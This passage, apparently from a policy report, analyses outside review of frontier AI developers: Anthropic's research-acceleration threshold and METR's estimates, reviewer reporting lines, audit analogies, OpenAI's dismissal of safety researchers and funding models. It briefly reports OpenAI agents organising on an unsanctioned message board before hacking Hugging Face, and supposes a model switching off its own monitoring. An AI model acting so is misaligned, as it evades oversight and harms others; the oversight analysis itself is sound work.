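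Anthropic set no such mark for acceleration. Its policy sets the factor of 2 but not how to measure it, because the company said it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would be decisive. Anthropic therefore relied on judgement when it stated publicly that the speed-up was still below 2, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. The central estimate in the private version of the report was only just below 2.

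Anthropic seems to have asked whether its best estimate had reached 2. METR, which thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, seems to have asked whether the true figure might have reached 2. Their answers came from nearly the same evidence, and both are defensible because the policy doesn't specify which question to ask.

METR could still agree that catastrophic risk from those models was low, because the threshold is meant to give an early warning. The threat Anthropic considers most important is self-reinforcing progress that multiplies effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion in a year, and a threshold crossed only at that point would come too late to be useful.

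The disagreement mattered because Anthropic decides whether its own requirement for external review applies. Under its policy, it must get a full external review of a risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and if it makes significant redactions. METR reviewed this part of the August report anyway, as part of its larger assessment, but it did so because Anthropic had agreed to give it access. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review and had not.

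### One estimate and several verdicts

By October, Anthropic had newer models and METR had made its own measurement. METR's measurement shows how much depends on the rule for deciding, but it can't show whether the company was right about the July models.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

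The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR got 1.4 using models from all developers. The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose models count.

| Rule for deciding | Figure to use | Crossed by October? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must be at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
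| The best estimate must round to 2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| The whole interval must be above 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Part of the interval may be above 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Every reasonable method must give at least 2 | 1.1 | No |
| One reasonable method must give at least 2 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Only AI's share of the increase counts | About 1.7 | No |
| Models from all developers count | 1.4 | No |

The figure of 1.7 for AI's share uses METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's policy does not require subtracting the other 20% or so, because automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

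METR's baseline also differs from the one in the policy. Anthropic must compare current progress with its fastest extended period before AI helped much, and METR warned that the company's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

Unsurprisingly, people drew different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, judged the rate to be around 2 overall, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

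A plan would have committed Anthropic to one row of the table before anyone knew the estimate. The right row depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that missing a real crossing is *k* times as costly as a false alarm, and that *p* is the probability that the threshold has been crossed. Treating it as crossed then has the lower expected cost if:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If 1.9 is taken as the midpoint and the upper half of METR's interval roughly follows a normal curve, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. Anthropic should then act as if it had crossed the threshold whenever missing a real crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for an early warning about AI that builds its own successors. The 40% leaves out doubts about the method and baseline, which could raise or lower it, but even at 10%, a missed crossing would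 only have to be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

### What a plan cannot fix

Pre-registration cannot fix a poor test. If Anthropic had pre-registered its February staff survey, it would have had to explain why it followed up only on the worrying answers. But the survey's answer options would still have been too coarse, and the result would have been nearly as uninformative.

A plan also cannot keep a test useful once models score so high that it barely distinguishes between them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer could prepare for this by registering the score at which it will retire a test and the harder test that will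 replace it. Otherwise it will choose the replacement when it already has a good idea of how its models will do.

New risks are a more basic problem, because nobody can register a test for a danger they haven't thought of. A plan written in early 2026 probably wouldn't have included a test for agents using an unsanctioned message board to organise a hack. A reviewer that spent all its time on registered tests could miss the most important thing happening in the company, so the plan should leave some of that time unassigned.

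Finally, a developer can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. This prevents secret changes, but the public may not learn of a new threshold until the day it applies. Version 3.4 took effect one week before the date the August report covers. A developer could avoid suspicion by applying new thresholds only to models it has not yet tested.

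### Fixed rules and judgement

Anthropic has a reasonable case for flexibility. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would be informative in 2026, and a company that had committed to the 2023 tests might now be relying on benchmarks that every model passes. A rigid rule can also block the release of a harmless model. Anthropic therefore asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a score on a named test. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

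Mowshowitz expects developers to use judgement whatever criteria they write down. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, they will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. If a model looks dangerous without crossing one, they will probably act as if it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. He still wants them to honour a threshold when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons to discount it. He would allow a developer to loosen a rule on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

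Judgement is also hard to check when the categories have no definitions. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it changed a rating from February in the same direction. Mowshowitz doubts that either term has a strict definition. To Anthropic's credit, the change was towards caution, but a reviewer who agrees that a risk is "low" has agreed to very little if the word has no definition.

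A rule can be stricter when crossing its threshold has milder consequences. If a crossing halts development, a false alarm is very disruptive, and the developer has every reason to dispute the measurement or rewrite the policy. If a crossing only brings in an outside reviewer and a round of harder tests, a false alarm takes up a few weeks of work. Anthropic could easily have adopted a mechanical rule for its early warning, such as requiring a full external review as soon as any part of the interval is above 2. Under that rule, the October estimate would have triggered a review without anyone having to agree on whether 1.9 is nearly 2.

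## What separate reporting lines protect

A rule can trigger an outside review automatically, but someone still has to decide what to do about the result. A reviewer's reporting line is the person or body that receives its findings and holds it accountable for its work. If that person also needs the model to launch on time, they may not pass on an unfavorable finding.

### Five recipients for the same finding

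Suppose a reviewer finds, ten days before a launch, that the new model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 trials. The developer would need a month to fix this.

A reviewer who answers to the product team must report problems to the people with the most to lose from a delay, who can call the finding out of scope and hire a different reviewer next year. Something similar reportedly happened inside OpenAI, though the warning came from staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about the months before the Hugging Face hack. According to the letter, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the latest models during tests, and the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep launches on schedule.

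A safety team is more likely to understand the finding and want the fault fixed, but the head of safety often works for the same chief executive as the head of product and can't win every argument. A board committee can overrule the chief executive if it hears about the finding in time. A regulator with the right powers can order a delay even if the company objects. The public can't order one, but once the finding is published, nobody at the company can claim not to have known about it.

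| The reviewer answers to | Who can narrow its scope | Who can end its work | Who can ignore the finding | Who can hold them to account for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | Product managers | Product managers | Product managers | Executives, if they hear about it |
| The safety team | The head of safety or the chief executive | The head of safety or the chief executive | The chief executive | The board, if it hears about it |
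| A board committee | The committee, or managers who withhold access | The committee | The committee | Shareholders and courts; at OpenAI, also two state attorneys general |
| A regulator | Legislators and the regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Legislators and courts |
| The public | The developer, by limiting access | The developer, by withdrawing access | Anyone | Customers and voters, if enough of them care |

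### How the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the auditor

Auditors of American companies once answered, in practice, to the managers whose accounts they checked. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron's managers complained. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

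Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July. It made several changes for companies with publicly traded shares:

- The audit committee, a group of board members who may not take consulting fees from the company, now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. It also settles the auditor's disputes with management.
- The auditor may not sell the same client bookkeeping, the design of financial systems or several other services. The committee must approve most other work in advance.
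- The partner who leads the audit must hand over to another after five years, although the firm can stay.
- A new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can discipline them.

Under the Act, Enron's managers would no longer have had the formal power to fire Andersen, but Andersen could still have given in to Enron over Bass.

Other rules make it hard for a company to drop its auditor quietly. A listed company must announce within four business days that its auditor has left, and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer can often let a reviewer's contract lapse without telling anyone.

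Auditors also have a way to report illegal acts to the government, which they rarely use but managers know about. Under a 1995 law, if an auditor finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct, it must report the act to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its report.

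### Whether audits improved

Financial reporting probably improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though it is hard to say which change was responsible. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and concluded that the quality of reporting appeared to have risen, but that the research linking the rise to the Act was weak. Several things changed at once, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen may have frightened the other audit firms into being more careful.

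The evidence is better for inspection by a public body. Some foreign governments would not let the PCAOB inspect local audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is roughly what one would expect if auditors are stricter when someone other than the client can check their work.

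Rotating audit partners seems to do some good. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans found that companies discovered and corrected more old errors after a new partner took over. They found no change in how often new errors occurred.

Management appears to have kept some of the power that the law transferred to the audit committee. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 auditors from three of the largest firms for a 2010 paper, *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors described committees as much more active and knowledgeable than before the Act. But in many cases they still saw management as the main influence on hiring and dismissing auditors, and they often found committees passive in disputes.

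The usual objection to the Act is that the committee still pays the auditor with the company's money, and its members sit on a board with the chief executive. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore raised a similar objection within months of the Act, in their article on honest auditors and bad audits. They wanted auditors to have fixed-term contracts that the client could not end early or renew. Committee appointment and partner rotation don't achieve this, because the audit firm can still hope to keep the client for decades.

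### The board committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is somewhat like an audit committee for safety. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce will give the committee its full findings and can take a dispute to it directly. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI must approve each person it sends. OpenAI's managers have also influenced what assessors look at. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors' work in September.

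The committee formally has more power than an audit committee, which cannot stop a product. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. Directors deciding safety and security matters must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms before letting OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

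The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models he meant or whether an outside reviewer's finding prompted either formal request. The testimony is still better evidence than anything in the system cards that a reporting line to the board can matter.

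The campaign has several doubts about the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. As of September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second by late October. Two directors who joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

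The committee also gets much of its information from the people it oversees. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. This may work well for a release, which everyone knows about in advance, but less well for a problem that managers have underestimated. Staff noticed OpenAI's agents using an unsanctioned message board in May 2026, two months before the agents hacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. If Apollo or METR had been reporting directly to the committee at the time, it would at least have had a second source.

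### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic's board approves changes to the safety policy, but the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the reviewers of risk reports. This is the closest Anthropic comes to the Sarbanes-Oxley model, because management can't choose the reviewers alone.

A separate reporting line does not remove the developer's other influence over the reviewer. Anthropic's managers still negotiate access and pay Accenture. The trust can also request a review, but it did not do so for the August risk report. It is unclear whom METR could turn to inside Anthropic in a serious dispute, and METR's main protection is that it can publish.

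The terms for publication improved in October. Сизов (2026) reports, in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. By contrast, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the assessment of its research speed-up that METR had begun in August.

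### Whether a reviewer may go to a government

A state reviewer such as the UK AI Security Institute is already part of a government. Whether other reviewers can report to a government depends on their contract and on whether the developer has broken a law.

In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One allows disclosures "required by law or court order" if the tester tries to limit what it discloses and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. None of the excerpts lets a tester volunteer a finding to a regulator. The contracts for the 2026 pilots may differ.

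Some laws override such contracts. Federal trade secrets law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret to an official, in confidence, only to report a suspected violation of the law. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation. Neither helps much when a model is dangerous but its developer has done nothing illegal.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, narrows that gap. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under the law for breaking its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a reviewer that caught a breach would have a suspected violation to report. But OpenAI writes that framework, and the campaign considers it weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*. The governance framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, for example, and says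 only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has likened METR's team to the resident examiners whom American regulators place inside the largest banks. Both work on the premises and see internal records. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the comparison is weakest on this point.

A bank examiner can by law look into all of a bank's affairs, and corruptly obstructing the examination is a crime. If the bank ignores a finding, the regulator can order changes, impose fines or remove executives. METR has none of these powers or protections, and it sees only what Anthropic agreed to show it, for as long as Anthropic wants it there.

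Payment doesn't explain the difference between bank examiners and METR. National banks pay for their supervision through fees to their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, while METR takes no fee from Anthropic. The banks can't refuse to pay or pick their examiner, so their fees give them little influence. A bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter, which is one reason to be wary of having several regulators compete for the same companies.

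METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, because it publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Bank examination reports are generally confidential, so depositors seldom learn what an examiner thought of their bank.

Banking also offers unusually good evidence that an inspector's employer affects the inspection. Many state-chartered American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. State examiners seemed to be more lenient partly because they were concerned about the local economy, and the paper found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Examiners can evidently be independent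 of a bank and still share the priorities of the government they work for.

Legal powers also don't help if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

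Even with a good reporting line, a reviewer inside a company relies on staff to tell it where to look. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI lets Apollo talk freely only to people on an approved list.

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around October 1, shortly before it set those terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

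OpenAI says it fired the three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the hack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

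The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

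In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They say Korbak did his best to follow the rules in place at the time. Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. After opening a sensitive email by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.

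Later reports concern a different outside organisation, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had worked with METR on the investigation. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared and why that was a reason to fire them.

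Outsiders can't tell who is right. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to keep a legitimate conversation private. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and perhaps could not without revealing the information it wants to protect. METR declined to comment.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make staff more cautious with reviewers, because employees cannot tell what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved employees in Apollo's pilot provides a clear rule, but it is much more restrictive than the open exchange Korbak and colleagues were defending.

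### Which laws protect staff and reviewers

SB 53 is the most relevant law for the three researchers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, probably including at least some of the three. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

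METR and Redwood are not on that list. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for how he talked to METR, SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations, though it might protect concerns he raised with his managers. California's general whistleblower law has the same gap, since it mainly covers reports to public bodies and to people with authority inside the company.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report fraud against shareholders. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers employees of their contractors. This could matter at Anthropic because of its share offering, but a report about a safety problem would be protected only if the company had also misled investors about it.

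OpenAI's internal policy covers a somewhat wider range of employee reports than these laws do. According to AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as gaps in testing and violations of the *Preparedness Framework*. Senior leaders review such reports, and the Safety and Security Committee may also review them. AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell whether the experts who review reports come from inside or outside the company.

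Reviewers have less protection than employees. California's laws stop a developer from punishing its own staff, but would not stop it from ending METR's access after a harsh report. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors, and from August 2026 it also applies to breaches of the AI Act. The directive may be of little use to a reviewer working in San Francisco.

### Where a good reporting line still fails

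A reviewer that reports to the board can still hope to be invited back. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI. It would have reason to worry about those terms even if it sent every finding straight to the committee. OpenAI could reduce that worry by letting only the committee end an assessment early, and by publicly announcing any reviewer's departure with the reviewer's comments, as listed companies must do when an auditor leaves.

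A board may also share management's interest in releasing a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a duty only to the mission, but the foundation it belongs to owns close to $200 billion of OpenAI shares, which will fund its charitable work. Holding back a valuable model could reduce the value of those shares. A director who sincerely believed that the money would cure diseases might be too easily persuaded to release the model.

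## Other ways to choose and pay the reviewer

Even a board committed to safety may be reading the work of a reviewer that management picked. A developer that hires a reviewer usually chooses it, pays it, sets the scope of its work and can end the work. The developer can therefore pick a lenient reviewer, reward it with repeat business, leave the worst problem out of the scope, or end the review when the reviewer finds a serious problem.

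A developer that loses one of its four powers over a reviewer still has the other three. For example, METR's donors pay for its work, but Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access, what it sees and how long the access lasts. The table shows who holds each power under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
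| Reviewer hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, after negotiation | Developer |
| Reviewer funded by donors | Developer, by admitting it | Donors | Developer and reviewer | Developer or donors |
| Industry pool with assignment | Pool's administrator | All developers, through a levy | Administrator | Administrator |
| Government institute with voluntary access | Developer, by admitting it | Taxpayers | Developer and institute | Developer or government |
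| Auditor under Illinois's new law | Developer | Developer | Legislature | Developer, which must then hire another |

### An industry pool with assigned reviewers

In an industry pool, every developer above a certain size pays into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. An administrator pays for reviews from the fund and assigns reviewers to developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

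Suppose six developers each need one review a year, and the administrator assigns them at random among five reviewers. Each reviewer can expect 1.2 reviews a year, whatever it wrote last time. If developers could reject reviewers, one that annoyed a single developer would lose a sixth of its expected work, and one known for being strict could lose all of it. The administrator should therefore accept an objection only if the developer identifies a real conflict of interest.

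The cost should not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a review lasting several months costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

Expertise is a harder problem, because Apollo specialises in AI deception and SecureBio in biology, so they can't simply swap jobs. The administrator would have to draw names within each specialty, where there may be only two or three candidates. A newly assigned reviewer also needs time to learn the company's systems, which could delay a release. Fixed terms of about three years would reduce these delays, but each reviewer would still learn about several rival companies' systems over time, and developers would worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

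The pool's administrator is the obvious target for capture. If the developers run the pool, they can keep strict reviewers off the list or underfund the pool. Developers have pooled money before. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, but the fund pays for research and doesn't assign reviewers to its donors' releases.

The US Congress nearly created such a system for credit ratings. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to rate each new structured security. Inflated ratings of these securities had contributed to the financial crisis. The final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up the board. One objection was that agencies guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The same could happen with reviewers of AI deployments, so a pool would also need a way to check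 their work and drop those who do it badly.

Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay the reviewer, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This could work for ordinary accidents but works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer that has covered a developer for up to $1 billion loses no more if the damage reaches $1 trillion. Brundage and colleagues consider insurance more suitable for risks from using AI systems than for the deeper uncertainties of developing them. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers took on this role.

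### Donors

Philanthropic funding is the quickest alternative to set up, because it needs no law and no agreement among competitors, and METR already relies on it. The donors control the reviewer's pay, and because they could stop paying, they also have some power to end the review. Some donors may also own shares in the developer.

Long grants would help, because a donor that commits five years of funding in advance cannot easily punish a finding in the second year. But donors still cannot give the reviewer access to the developer. Charities would also be paying to check some of the world's most valuable companies, and they could reasonably decide to spend the money on something else.

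### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), take no fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has far fewer resources. For comparison, they put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20.

Public money does not give an institute access to unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to American organisations and the British institute, and Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere feared they were at a disadvantage. Within the American government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, while CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access. A government that wants to gain or keep access has some reason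 not to upset the developer.

CAISI also shows how much an institute can depend on politicians. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration replaced it with CAISI. Trump had also rolled back Biden-era requirements for safety evaluation (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). But in May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CGTN (2026) attributes the change in policy to the arrival of Mythos.

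A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then changed its mind during the hiring process. It chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Burns would have brought close knowledge of the developers and ties to them. But a director politicians can replace that easily may hesitate to publish something they dislike.

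The rules for American reviews have not been very transparent either. Trump signed an order in June requiring, by August 1, a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials met the deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details before a White House briefing. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the details. Unless the criteria are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer applied them properly.

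Governments also have other dealings with the companies they test. In 2025, the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services and supporting economic growth. In the United States, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while another part of the government was using its model. If CAISI published a harsh finding about Anthropic in those circumstances, readers might wonder whether the finding was meant to punish the company, even if every test was sound.

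Government institutes are probably best suited to review dangerous details, because they can use classified knowledge and staff with security clearances. The public may therefore learn little from their reviews. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, though they say the British institute shares more than most.

A law can allow outside review without the developer's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model. The Commission, not the developer, can choose the reviewer, set the scope and end the work. These evaluations are mainly for cases where ordinary requests for information have not produced enough information or a serious risk has come up, so they are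 not a routine check before each release.

### Licensed auditors and the people who check them

Governments could let developers hire private auditors, but only licensed ones. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor could lose its licence as well as its client, and the law could set the minimum scope of the audit. Private firms can also hire staff faster than a government can, and pay them more.

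Accountants are already moving into this market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint service from the accountants' association AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. This is useful for businesses that buy AI agents, but it does not review how a frontier developer trains its models.

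Financial regulators often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A reviewer that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and at least eleven to stay below 10%. Few countries have that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that reviewers should also take other work.

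A strict licence could also shrink a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Large accounting firms have many more people, but few of them understand model training, and the firms often sell consulting to the companies they would audit. The paper therefore suggests that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors and academics could train as auditors.

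Established firms may try to shape the licence to suit themselves. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications that Desai proposes. The proposal may still be good, but someone with no stake in an existing firm should write the licensing exam.

Someone also has to inspect the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to do it, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms. The nonprofit would set standards, repeat some audits with the same access the original auditors had, and fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would mostly work after the fact, so it need not delay releases, but another organisation would see the developers' secrets.

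The PCAOB's history shows how such a body can fail. Between 2015 and 2017, executives at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. One of the leakers was looking for a job at KPMG. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Politicians can also threaten such a body. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

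To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments be able to appoint and remove members of the new body's board, and that many of its members come from outside both AI and auditing. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality. This would be better than nothing, but any money from AI companies would give the people checking the auditors the same conflict of interest.

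### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit provides. The level describes the strength of the evidence rather than the safety of the company, so a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer is dangerous.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
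|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some private information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training records, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
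| AAL-3, high | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks of hardware, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI seems close to AAL-2, since Apollo can see some training records and talk to some staff. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, so the list of approved employees could keep the pilot below that level.

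AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay the reviewer. Accenture could not reach that level while Anthropic pays it directly, however much access it gets. METR takes no fee but also falls short, because it has no authority to examine whatever it chooses and Anthropic can end its access.

The paper allows developers to pay auditors at the two lower levels, where auditors have the least evidence and rely most on the developer's word. This may be backwards, because sparse evidence leaves more room for unconscious bias. The best reply is that a lower-level audit also supports weaker conclusions, so a biased one should mislead people less. But that is true only if readers notice the level, and many will probably notice only that the company passed an audit. At AAL-2, the paper calls for extra safeguards, such as cooling-off periods and revenue from more than one source.

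Two other parts of the design would limit the developer's power over scope. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not see, as financial auditors sometimes do. An audit's conclusion should also lapse automatically once its assumptions stop being true, for example when the developer changes a model's safeguards. This would prevent the developer from showing customers a favourable report that is out of date.

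The paper does not settle who should pay. It recommends urgent research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

### What current rules demand

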